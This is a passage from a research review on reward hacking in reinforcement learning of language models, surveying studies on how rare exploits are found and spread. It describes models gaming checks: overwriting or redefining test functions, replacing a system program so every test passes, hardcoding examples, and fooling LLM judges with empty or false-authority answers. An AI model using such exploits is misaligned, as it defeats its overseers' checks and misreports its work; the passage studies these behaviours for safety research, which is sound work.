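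Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration to produce hacking in the document setting. They sampled more rollouts per prompt and raised the upper clipping bound, a change that increased entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Harder problems also made hacking more consistent, as one would expect from the three-action example. In a separate set of prompted runs, the 32B Olmo model learned to hack faster with a smaller KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point.

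These results fit the argument that limited exploration prevents hacking, but they do not isolate the effect of entropy. The clipping bound and the group size changed together, and a larger group finds rare exploits more often at any level of entropy. The researchers list hack rates and distance from the starting model among their metrics, but not entropy. The contrast between Olmo and GPT-OSS is also confounded, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS extensively as a reasoning model, while the Olmo models in the document setting had received only a short course of instruction training. GPT-OSS might have started with less varied outputs, a stronger tendency to solve tasks legitimately, or both.

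Some later experiments leave the policy almost nothing to discover. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct solution would fail, and the system prompt hinted at two ways to pass. The policy didn't have to think of the exploit and had no honest way to earn the reward. This design is useful for studying the consequences of hacking, but its hack rates don't show whether the policy would have found the exploits without hints.

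### Exploits found without hints

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b by reinforcement learning alone, with no hints or synthetic documents. They used a varied set of hackable environments, mostly for software engineering. Some were existing coding environments, a few of which they edited to allow more interesting hacks, and others had custom-built weaknesses. Both models learned to hack reliably and found the first exploits fairly easily.

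The exploits included overwriting tests, reading and returning expected outputs, ending programs early and computing answers before a timer started. In one environment, the researchers had protected many tests against overwriting and special-casing, expecting the model to need a different trick for each problem. GPT-OSS instead replaced a basic system program that the test harness relied on, which made every run appear to succeed on every problem in the environment.

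GPT-OSS-120b had failed to learn hacking from documents alone in the UK experiment, but here it learned without any information about the exploits. It found two of the same kinds of exploit, ending the program early and making every comparison come out equal. The model was the same, so the environments and training method must account for the difference. Yudelson and Ivanov offered more kinds of exploit and changed the mix of tasks during training (a curriculum), partly to encourage exploration. They used no KL penalty, but neither did the UK runs with documents. A policy that earns reward from an easy exploit may become more likely to try others, though the experiment did not test this separately.

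Kimi started with a lower tendency to hack and never found an exploit in SWE-Fixer, one of the software environments. The researchers struggled to find good settings for its training and suggest that this may be why. They also acknowledge that they may have tried too few seeds, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

The trained models still explored little when Yudelson and Ivanov moved them to unfamiliar environments. Often a model tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped. In a maze task, the model could have searched the file system for the program that computed the reward. It rarely looked, but the few times it found the file, it exploited it successfully. Infrequent searching, rather than inability to carry out the exploit, therefore limited hacking in this task. These tests took place after training, but the same limit would apply to a policy during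 training.

### A production run that controlled entropy

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from Xiaomi, is unusual because it describes both hacking and deliberate control of entropy in the same production run. At each step, the developers sampled 16 rollouts for each of 1,568 prompts, or about 25,000 in total. They allowed token probabilities to change by much larger factors than usual, with initial clipping bounds of 0.2 and 5 instead of the typical 0.8 and 1.2. When entropy fell too low, they widened the bounds for tokens with positive advantage and narrowed them for tokens with negative advantage. They did the reverse when entropy rose too high.

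Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the run for both models, but a grader set their reward to zero before the advantages were computed. The run therefore doesn't show whether keeping entropy up would cause hacking to spread if hacks earned reward. Even 2% of such a batch is about 500 rollouts, which is plenty for training to reinforce hacks that are rewarded.

Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, eight pass honestly, one passes by hacking and seven fail. If the hack counts as a pass, the group's mean reward is 0.5625, and the hack's reward is 0.4375 above the mean. If a grader resets the hack's reward to zero, the mean becomes 0.5 and the hack falls 0.5 below it, so the update makes the hack less likely instead of more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, in which passing submissions receive no reward if a judge classifies them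 as hacks.

Xiaomi also lowered the base rate of hacking before reinforcement learning. The model had tended to hack in early experiments, so the developers trained it on examples in which it recognised the faulty reasoning and corrected it. They removed leaked solutions from the environments and restricted network access too. Because Xiaomi used so many protections at once, we can't tell from the low hack rate how entropy affected hacking.

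In a smaller comparison, Xiaomi tested part of this protection by training one of the models on code with and without the online grader, which also favours better-written solutions among those that pass. Without the grader, the policy increasingly relaxed validation checks, suppressed errors and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. These workarounds are familiar to any programmer and became more common under pressure to pass tests, so the policy did not need to discover anything rare.

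### Exploits missing from the record

Developers can report an exploit only if the environment allows it, the policy samples it and someone notices it. Suppose a set of environments contains 100 loopholes and auditors notice every one that training finds. Whether training finds 90 or five, the report lists only those, so it can't show what share training missed. If early entropy collapse prevented a hack, the run would look just like one in an environment with no loophole.

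Some hacks go unnoticed even after the verifier rewards them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts at software tasks from a set used to fine-tune an existing model. In 19.4% of them, the submitted code passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the task described. The audit also found wrong fixes in 2.3% of the rewarded rollouts it sampled from an Nvidia collection. Many may be honest mistakes, but they still count as hacks by definition. Training on such data can make hacking more common at the start of later reinforcement learning. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, models learned to hack when just 1% of their fine-tuning data consisted of hacking examples, and the behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning.

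Finding the exploits that a policy never sampled takes a separate search. Xiaomi built an agent to do this and gave it examples of hacks from early experiments. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the agent uncovered many exploits that the developers had not seen during training. It found more after each round of repairs, until it could no longer exploit any environment. This is the most direct evidence from a production system that ordinary training leaves exploits undiscovered. It does not show that entropy collapse was the reason, because the agent was looking for weaknesses, while a policy in training is mostly trying to solve its tasks. Some of the exploits might also have turned up in a longer run. To measure how many rare exploits training misses, researchers need to know each exploit's base rate beforehand, and so far they have done this mainly in experiments on small models.

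## How rare can an exploit be and still be found before entropy runs out?

Each time the policy is rewarded for a rare exploit, that exploit becomes more likely. Most other updates strengthen common behaviour, which takes probability away from anything the policy seldom does. The exploit spreads only if its gains exceed these losses before the policy stops sampling it or the run ends.

Suppose rewards raise the exploit's probability by a fraction g per step on average, while the narrowing of the policy lowers it by a fraction d. As long as the exploit is rare, its probability at step t is roughly

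p_t ≈ p_0 · e^((g − d)t)

If g is larger than d, the exploit reaches half of all rollouts after about ln(0.5/p_0)/(g − d) steps. If d is larger, the exploit fades. With net growth of 7% per step, an exploit that starts out ten times rarer needs only 33 more steps. These averages become unreliable when a batch contains fewer than one exploit on average, because most steps then only narrow the policy and the outcome depends on whether the exploit happens to be sampled.

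### Exploits that training found

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems with a loophole in the grading. They told the model that a function called run_tests would evaluate its solution, but did not show it the function. If the model's code defines its own run_tests, that version replaces the real one, so the model can earn full reward with a function that checks nothing. They gave the model no hints or examples of this exploit.

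In an earlier version of this environment, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses before training. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about 0.23 attempts per step, or one every four steps. Hacking took over within 80 to 100 steps, so its rate grew by about 7% per step on average. After 200 steps, the trained models hacked in 79% of their evaluation responses. In another 14%, they solved the problem but also overwrote the test function. In the 2026 study, all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems ended in hacking.

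Some of this growth may not have depended on successful hacks. A correct solution that also overwrites run_tests earns full reward, so training reinforces the overwriting along with the solution. When Wong and colleagues dropped every successful hack from training, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs, because failed attempts and correct solutions with overwritten tests remained. The rate of successful hacks can therefore understate how often training reinforces overwriting run_tests.

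Runs were less likely to discover the exploit when the problems were easier. On the standard set, which Qwen3-4B initially solved about 20% of the time, every unmonitored run learned to hack. On an easier set, with an initial success rate of 49%, only 60% of runs did, and those runs started about 70 steps later on average. Wong and colleagues then extended the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps and saw little change in hacking. This resembles the early-collapse argument's prediction that discovery becomes less likely as training continues. But honest solutions also become more common during training, which reduces an exploit's advantage whether or not entropy has collapsed.

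A cheaper experiment covers a wider range of base rates. In the work behind Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company, which offers hosted model training, asked Llama 3.2-1B to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each run lasted 100 steps, with a batch size of 128:

| Rewarded word | Base rate | Expected uses per step at the start | Steps until half the responses used it |
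|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 2.0 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 0.60 | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 0.40 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.20 | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Above a base rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate saved three to five steps, as steady exponential growth would predict. At lower rates, the relationship becomes steeper in these figures, although Prime Intellect describes it as flattening. "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" and took at least 55 steps longer, though rarity may not be the only reason. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, whereas rewarding "Tuesday" changed the stories, and the frequency of nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points.

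Prime Intellect concluded that there is no safe rarity threshold, but it tested nothing rarer than 0.16%. Even that figure is uncertain, because the three lowest base rates match one, two and three occurrences in 640 responses. If the company measured them that way, the true rate for "Tuesday" could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The task also made discovery unusually easy, because the verifier always accepted the word and the prompt set no competing constraints.

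### How a few examples can seed an exploit

Khalifa and colleagues showed that a model needs little fine-tuning before it can find an exploit. They first trained eight open models on their arithmetic puzzle by reinforcement learning alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack it, while the other six got better at solving it.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including the fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) that passed by cheating. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it could not find an answer.

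The fine-tuned models still hacked close to 0% of the time at the start of reinforcement learning, but most began to exploit the tests within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero and Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero for the whole run.

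A further test varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total at 2,000. In all three models, hacking started later with a 5% share than with 10% or 20%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only the timing, and every run reached a hacking rate of about 80%. For two Qwen models with 3 billion parameters, it also affected the final hacking rate. The 5% runs levelled off at about 19% and 40%, and the others at 45% to 52%.

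Seeding also influenced which exploit the models found during training. The seeded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test file, as its examples did. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without examples, instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. We can therefore infer little about the base rate of a particular exploit from a model's general willingness to cheat.

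### Exploits that training did not find

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to elicit hacking. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and a separate vulnerable verifier for each kind. The problem descriptions included disguised hints from which a model could work out the exploit.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried single and repeated attempts, and varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. In EleutherAI's published example run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that measure included honest but faulty programs that passed because the tests were weak.

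EleutherAI suspected that when Qwen3 models learn to hack one problem, they do not readily hack others. To check, it fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen3 exploited fewer than 5%.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite tests in every one of Wong and colleagues' runs on the standard problems. Their single exploit worked on all of those problems, so any rollout could find it. EleutherAI's exploits each worked on only a fraction of the problems. Suppose an exploit has a base rate of 0.09% on the problems that allow it. If every problem allows it, training with 256 rollouts per step samples it about once every four steps. If only one problem in 26 allows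 it, only about ten of those rollouts can use it, and training samples it about once every 110 steps.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports another negative result, this time with a measured base rate. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using other language models as judges. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:", and the researchers defined 14 patterns of this kind. Before training, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses (0.011%) matched any of them. Even if the judge accepted every match, a step with 256 rollouts would contain an average of about 0.03 rewarded exploits. In three control runs against the most easily fooled judge, no pattern took hold within 300 steps.

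### Predicting which exploit comes first

To study discovery at higher base rates, Lyu and colleagues seeded the 14 patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage.

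They then calculated each pattern's exposure before reinforcement learning began. Before one of their later runs, the policy falsely claimed that an "advanced algorithm" had confirmed the answer in 2.13% of 4,000 sampled responses. The judge accepted this claim of authority on 61% of 471 test problems. Multiplying the two rates gives an exposure of 1.3%, or 3.33 expected rewarded exploits per step of 256 rollouts. The judge accepted another pattern, which merely asserted that the answer could be proven, 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59% of responses, which gives 1.35 per step. The claim of authority, which had the higher expected count, took hold first, at step 60.

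The main experiment had 33 seeded runs and the three unseeded controls, with seven judges in all. Lyu and colleagues defined onset as the point where a pattern's rate of successful exploitation had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. At least one pattern reached onset in 12 runs, and the first to do so was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified six of these 12 patterns, and the policy's base rate alone two.

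The 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. Six further runs are a stronger test because each has its own starting policy. The researchers seeded these runs with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure ranked the two differently from either the acceptance rate or the base rate. Exposure identified the first exploit in all six runs.

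In four more runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule and recorded their prediction in advance. Predictions based on exposure were correct in three. Blocking the pattern that had won before delayed the first exploit by only 10 or 20 steps, because another pattern took its place. Removing one common exploit may therefore cause little delay if another is almost as exposed.

Exposure also predicted timing. The line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the first exploits is

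ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 · ln x

where t is the onset step and x is the number of rewarded exploits expected per step at the start. Since 1.03 is close to 1, doubling x roughly halves the wait. A pattern that starts at 4 per step should pass the threshold near step 68, and one that starts at 2 should do so near step 138. The patterns that passed it had each collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then, so onset seems to require a fairly stable number of rewards. Steady exponential growth would instead make the wait depend on the logarithm of the base rate. A measure based on that idea tracked onset somewhat less closely than exposure did, but 14 onsets are too few to settle which law holds.

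No pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step passed the threshold in the main runs. On hard problems, 12 of the 13 runs with a pattern at or above that level had an onset, and none of the other eight did. This limit applies only to the first exploit. In the later two-pattern runs, some patterns that started below it replaced the first exploit.

### Why exposure was not enough on easy problems

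Every onset in Lyu and colleagues' main runs came on hard problems. The researchers compared 12 pairs of runs with the same judge and starting policy but different problems. The original model solved the hard problems about 17% of the time and the easy ones 76%. In seven pairs, a pattern took hold on the hard problems only, and this never happened on the easy problems only. Some patterns on easy problems did not spread even though they started with as many as 9.4 expected rewards per step, nearly five times the apparent threshold.

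GRPO strengthens a response only if it scores above its group's average. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems and almost two thirds on easy ones. A pattern that a judge accepts 63% of the time is therefore far better than average on hard problems and about average on easy ones. GRPO also strengthens a rewarded response more when fewer responses in its group succeed. The easy and hard problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty was not the only difference, but Wong and colleagues' results on easier programming problems are consistent with this explanation.

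Prime Intellect's results show when this protection fails. In another set of runs, the company rewarded a model both for using the word "silver" and for a writing task scored on up to nine checks. When a response had to pass every check to earn the task reward, which almost never happened, "silver" reached half the responses in 38 steps. It took 58 to 77 steps with moderately difficult scoring, and 47 to 51 when the task was so easy that the model always earned full marks.

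The difference is in how the exploit earns reward. Prime Intellect added the reward for "silver" to the task reward, so a response that passed every check could still score higher by including the word. Lyu and colleagues' judges gave an exploit and a correct answer the same reward. Easy problems protect against an exploit that replaces solving the problem, but not against one that adds reward to a correct solution.

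### Why the same base rate can lead to different onsets

A policy's base rate of hacking does not determine the step at which hacking takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, covering 33 combinations of model, problems and settings. Most of the runs used the loophole that lets a model define its own run_tests. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts hacked, counting failed attempts to hack and correct solutions with deliberately weakened tests. A policy that hacked more before training sometimes reached onset later than one that hacked less.

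Deng and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt from the same starting policy, and reward hacking began earlier with more rollouts. Going from 16 to 64 quadruples the expected number of samples of a rare exploit at each step. It also gives the optimiser more data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a higher chance of discovery.

A lower learning rate also favoured honest work in these runs. At less than half the usual rate, two groups of real runs and the simulated runs all had exactly the same median onset. Deng and colleagues counted runs that never reached onset as if they had reached it at the last step, so the most likely explanation is that most runs never reached it. A lower learning rate reduces the effect of each rewarded exploit on the policy, but it also slows the narrowing of the policy, so it is hard to predict in general whether it helps an exploit take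 hold before entropy runs out.

Training on easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders, even though easy problems have a protective effect. An easy-first order leaves the hard problems until last. Correct solutions then become scarce, so they compete less with any exploit the policy has found. With the same problems and the same starting policy, hacking began 96.6% later on average under four orders that Deng and colleagues designed to delay it than under four simpler orders.

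Chance also affects onset. When the researchers used five real runs to predict the median onset of five more with identical settings, the average error was 23.5%, compared with 11.3% for their simulator. The simulator tracks the probability that the policy will solve, hack or fail each problem, samples outcomes, and updates all the probabilities using effects learned from earlier runs. These include effects between problems, so hacking on one can raise the rate of hacking on another. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to rank settings for the larger one. The rank correlation with the real onsets was 0.85.

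A second loophole shows why it matters whether an exploit works on many problems. A program could earn full reward by passing the examples in the prompt, even if it failed on other inputs. At first, most programs that did this were ordinary wrong solutions, and deliberate hardcoding was much rarer. Hardcoding eventually dominated, probably because a model can hardcode the examples of any problem, whereas a particular wrong algorithm rarely helps on others.

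These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues found that exposure predicted which of several patterns would win within a run, where all the patterns shared the same settings. Deng and colleagues compared timing across settings, which change how much effect each reward has.

### No threshold holds across the experiments

The studies disagree sharply about how many samples an exploit needs:

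| Exploit and model | Base rate | Expected per step at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting run_tests, Qwen3-4B | 0.09% | 0.23 attempts | Took over in 80 to 100 steps |
| Using "Tuesday", Llama 3.2-1B | 0.16% | 0.20 rewards | In 47.7% of responses at step 100 |
| Fooling the judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, unseeded | 0.011% | At most 0.03 rewards | No onset in 300 steps |
| Fooling the judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, seeded | At least 0.75% | At least 1.92 rewards | Lowest level at which a pattern took hold first |

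Wong and colleagues' exploit started at about an eighth of the lowest level at which any of Lyu and colleagues' patterns took hold first. Extending Lyu and colleagues' line down to 0.23 per step predicts an onset near step 1,280, yet the exploit took over in fewer than 100 steps. But none of the patterns that Lyu and colleagues seeded at 0.3%, three times Wong and colleagues' base rate, took hold in their 24 core runs.

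The length of the runs explains part of the 1.92 figure. The fitted line puts onset near step 280 for a pattern with one expected reward per step, and these runs stopped at step 300. Longer runs might well have had a lower threshold.

Training settings probably explain much of the rest. Wong and colleagues used a learning rate 70 times as high, although they trained only a small set of added weights, which usually requires a higher rate. They also sampled 16 rollouts per prompt instead of eight, which raises the advantage of a lone success from 2.65 to 3.87. No other seeded patterns competed with their exploit, whereas Lyu and colleagues' patterns competed with 13 others.

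An exploit must be sampled at least once to be found, which sets a looser limit. A run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts each has an even chance of sampling an exploit whose probability stays at about one in 148,000 per rollout. If the probability halves every 50 steps, it has to start at about one in 27,000 for the same even chance. A single sample will rarely be enough for the exploit to take over, so the practical limit is higher. The experiments leave a gap between 0.011%, where the unseeded controls failed, and 0.09%, where test overwriting succeeded. These two results come from different tasks and settings.

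### Estimating a base rate that is too low to count

Filling that gap requires measuring very low base rates, and counting exploits in ordinary samples quickly becomes expensive. EleutherAI tried a shortcut called importance sampling. The researchers write the opening words of the model's reasoning themselves, choosing words likely to lead to an exploit, and let the model continue. They then correct for having chosen the opening:

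estimated rate = average of [ E · p(y)/q(y) ]

E is 1 if the response contains a successful exploit and 0 otherwise. For an opening y, p(y) is the probability that the model would write it unaided, and q(y) is the probability that the researchers' method would produce it. To get natural openings, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then had the copy generate its own reasoning.

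The test used GPT-OSS-20b while it was being fine-tuned on exploits, not during reinforcement learning. Early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the method gave a rate of three in a billion, but direct sampling found about three in 10,000. An error that large would make any calculation of the chance of finding an exploit useless.

The trend over the first three checkpoints was more informative, perfectly separating six cases in which an exploit later became common from ten in which it did not. But most of the ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the task was much easier than predicting which exploits a real run will find.

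The method failed early on because it looked for deliberate exploits, while most early ones seemed accidental. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 exploits followed reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits later. If reinforcement learning follows the same course, a policy may first come across an exploit through ordinary variation in its work, which entropy collapse reduces.

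### Whether the failures needed entropy collapse

None of these studies published policy entropy over the course of training, so none can show that entropy collapse determined whether the model found the exploit. Wong and colleagues mention entropy collapse only when discussing 12 degenerate runs, out of 670, in which the model ended up producing worthless responses. All 12 involved a monitor or partial credit for passing some of the tests.

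Khalifa and colleagues suggest that seeding followed by reinforcement learning caused the policy to collapse around the hack. As evidence, they report that the seeded model hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely token, but 85.0% of the time under ordinary sampling. This is weak evidence, because a fully collapsed policy would behave almost identically in both cases.

Low base rates are enough to explain the clearest failure to learn an exploit. At a constant rate of 0.011%, Lyu and colleagues' unseeded policy would produce about eight exploits in 300 steps, but patterns in the seeded runs needed at least 234 rewards to take hold. The unseeded controls would therefore have failed even if the policy had kept all its initial variety. Khalifa and colleagues' clean-data control suggests the same. Removing 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples prevented hacking, though it probably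 didn't change the policy's overall entropy much. EleutherAI's Qwen3 runs are harder to interpret because they have no published base rate. Hacking did emerge when the researchers told the models to look for exploits, which suggests that the models could hack but rarely tried.

Collapse could still matter for exploits that start somewhat above these levels, and common sampling settings could prevent them from being sampled at all. Wong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both used a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability towards likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens once the others hold 95% of the probability. With the temperature applied first, as is usual, the less likely of two tokens never appears if its original probability is below about 11%. As the policy narrows, more tokens fall below the cutoff, and an exploit that needs one of them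 cannot occur while that token stays there. Lyu and colleagues sampled without either restriction.

In 76,800 rollouts from one of their runs, an unseeded policy produced five responses that fitted the patterns. A constant base rate of 0.011% would give about eight, and a rate that halves every 50 steps would give about two. Five is compatible with either, so the run doesn't settle whether an exploit's probability fell during training.

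## How does one rewarded exploit take over a policy?

An exploit spreads through the same updates that teach a model to solve problems honestly. GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of the other rollouts for the same prompt, so the size of the exploit's first update depends on how the others scored.

### A lone success gets a large update

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one prompt. Seven fail, and the eighth passes because it overwrites the tests. The mean reward is 0.125, so the exploit scores 0.875 above average. Many implementations divide by the sample standard deviation, which is 0.354 here and gives the exploit an advantage of about 2.5. (The population standard deviation gives 2.65.) When four of the eight programs pass, each pass gets only about 0.94:

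| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail |

An exploit therefore gets the largest advantage when every other rollout in its group fails. If an exploit always passes and appears once in a group of eight rollouts, its average advantage is 1.58 when honest attempts at the prompt succeed 20% of the time and 0.22 when they succeed 90% of the time. If the other seven rollouts all pass honestly, its advantage is zero, so prompts that the policy already solves every time do not help the exploit spread. These prompts can also make it less likely, because its advantage is −2.47 if the verifier rejects it while the seven honest programs pass. This fits the results of Wong and colleagues and of Lyu and colleagues, whose policies adopted exploits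 more readily on hard problems.

The advantage is zero only if the exploit earns the same reward as the honest rollouts. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so even a tiny bonus can give the exploit a large advantage. If seven honest rollouts score 0.90 and the exploit scores 0.91, the exploit's advantage is about 2.4, even with 0.0001 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

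Variation in the honest scores dilutes this effect. Suppose an exploit adds 0.2 to the reward of one rollout in eight. Its advantage is about 2.5 if the rollouts are otherwise equal, but averages only about 0.8 if their honest scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. An exploit can spread more easily when honest scores stop improving, as Prime Intellect saw in one of the experiments that rewarded the word "silver". The model was also told to avoid any word containing the letter "v", yet "silver" spread more readily even though the ban covered it. So many words contain a "v" that the ban held down the score for the visible task, and once that score levelled off, using "silver" was the main way left to increase the reward.

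### The more common behaviour pulls ahead

After the first few updates, an exploit competes with whatever else earns reward on the same prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give a formula for two behaviours with equal rewards. It applies to a single prompt and a softmax policy whose logits can each move independently:

d/dt ln(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂) · (1 − V)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the two behaviours, and V is the pass rate, the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. In the three-action example, the logit of a behaviour with probability π and reward 1 rises at a rate of π · (1 − V). The formula follows from this rule because the log of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their logits.

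The term π₁ − π₂ makes the more common behaviour's lead compound, because the policy samples that behaviour more often and so it gets more updates. The term 1 − V is the gap between the reward for a pass and the average reward. It is 0.8 when a fifth of rollouts pass and 0.01 when 99% do, so the lead grows quickly at first and then hardly at all. For example, if passes split 60/40 between honest solutions and exploits when 1% of rollouts fail, the split only reaches about 70/30 by the time 0.1% fail.

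Geodesic proved that if a policy starts out favouring one of two equally good actions, the ratio of their probabilities keeps rising in that action's favour as long as some worse action remains. It also simulated policies that start with the two actions equally likely. Exact updates would keep them equal, but training uses samples, so an action that happens to be sampled more in the first few steps gains a lead, which then reinforces itself. Identical starting policies ended up with very different mixtures of actions, especially when the batches were small and the steps large.

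Under this formula, a rare exploit usually loses ground to honest solutions. If honest solutions make up 20% of rollouts and the exploit 0.1%, the ratio of exploits to honest solutions falls by about 15% per unit of training time. The exploit can gain ground only on prompts where honest solutions are even rarer than it is. In this model, a takeover requires either such prompts or an exploit that earns more reward than honest solutions.

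Even without competition, an exploit spreads slowly at first. Suppose honest work never succeeds on a prompt, and the policy either uses the exploit or fails. An exploit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts then needs about 506 unit steps to reach half of them, and 452 of those steps pass before it reaches 1%. A rare exploit grows slowly even in percentage terms because each behaviour's logit moves in proportion to its own probability. Starting at 0.2% instead cuts the total to about 256 steps. Lyu and colleagues measured nearly the same relationship in a language model, where doubling the expected number of rewarded exploits roughly halved the wait.

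Actual training can be faster than the formula suggests. Most trainers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a weak but consistent signal can move the weights substantially. Li and colleagues note that under Adam, an accepted wrong answer can start behind the correct one and overtake it, which is impossible under the formula. This might partly explain why Wong and colleagues' policies adopted a rare exploit within 100 steps.

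### Why it matters how many prompts accept the exploit

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding an exploit on one prompt changes its probability on others. To see how much this matters, it helps to start from an idealised form of training in which it makes no difference. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model, r(y) is the reward for response y and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor before rescaling. Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 3% of the time. If β makes the factor 100, the correct answer rises to 89.1% and the wrong one to 8.9%. The ratio is still ten to one. In this ideal case, reinforcement learning makes hacks more common only by removing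 failures, and the mix of accepted answers stays as it was.

Training in practice takes many small steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and may not reach that ideal. Li and colleagues tested how far training departs from it on a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems using the digits 2 to 9. The verifier accepted the correct product and one particular wrong answer for each problem, so it had the same number of errors in every run. In some runs each problem had a different wrong answer, and in others several or all problems shared one.

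Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the correct answer 44% of the time, and wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers that the verifier accepted. After 400 steps, that second figure had changed as follows, in percentage points averaged over ten runs:

| Training method | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All 64 problems share one |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10.4 | +2.8 |
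| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −10.3 | +66.3 |

Training nearly eliminated wrong answers that worked on only one problem, but it usually amplified the one that worked on every problem. At the lower Adam learning rate, though, that answer's final share of accepted answers ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and half the runs ended below the starting share. Under plain gradient descent, its share rose to 100%, and true accuracy fell to zero.

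The learning rate also affected the outcome. At the two highest Adam learning rates, training amplified even wrong answers that earned reward on only one problem, and accuracy collapsed. At every learning rate where training converged, hacking was more common at the end of training when the same wrong answer earned reward on more problems.

To check that shared weights caused this, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the transformer. The number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even when all 64 accepted it, hacking fell by 9 points and accuracy reached 96%.

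The table of group advantages suggests why. When a problem accepts the wrong answer, the answer scores 1 − V above the average reward. When a problem rejects it, the answer scores V below. If the model gives this answer equally often on every problem, and a share u of them accept it, the net pressure is proportional to

u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V

The exploit should spread as long as it works on a larger share of prompts than the policy currently passes. An exploit that works on 60% of prompts gets a net push of +0.2 when the policy's pass rate is 40%, and −0.3 when it is 90%. Training can therefore amplify an exploit early and suppress it later, even if the verifier doesn't change.

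This is only a rough guide to direction. Li and colleagues found that other effects of shared weights were about as large. Under GRPO, hacking rose once about 27% of the problems accepted the same wrong answer, well below the initial pass rate of 47.5%. This was partly because fine-tuning had taught their model to give each wrong answer mainly on the problems that accepted it. When a quarter of the problems accepted an answer, about 68% of the model's probability of giving it fell on those problems, so the answer was rejected less often than the one-quarter share suggests.

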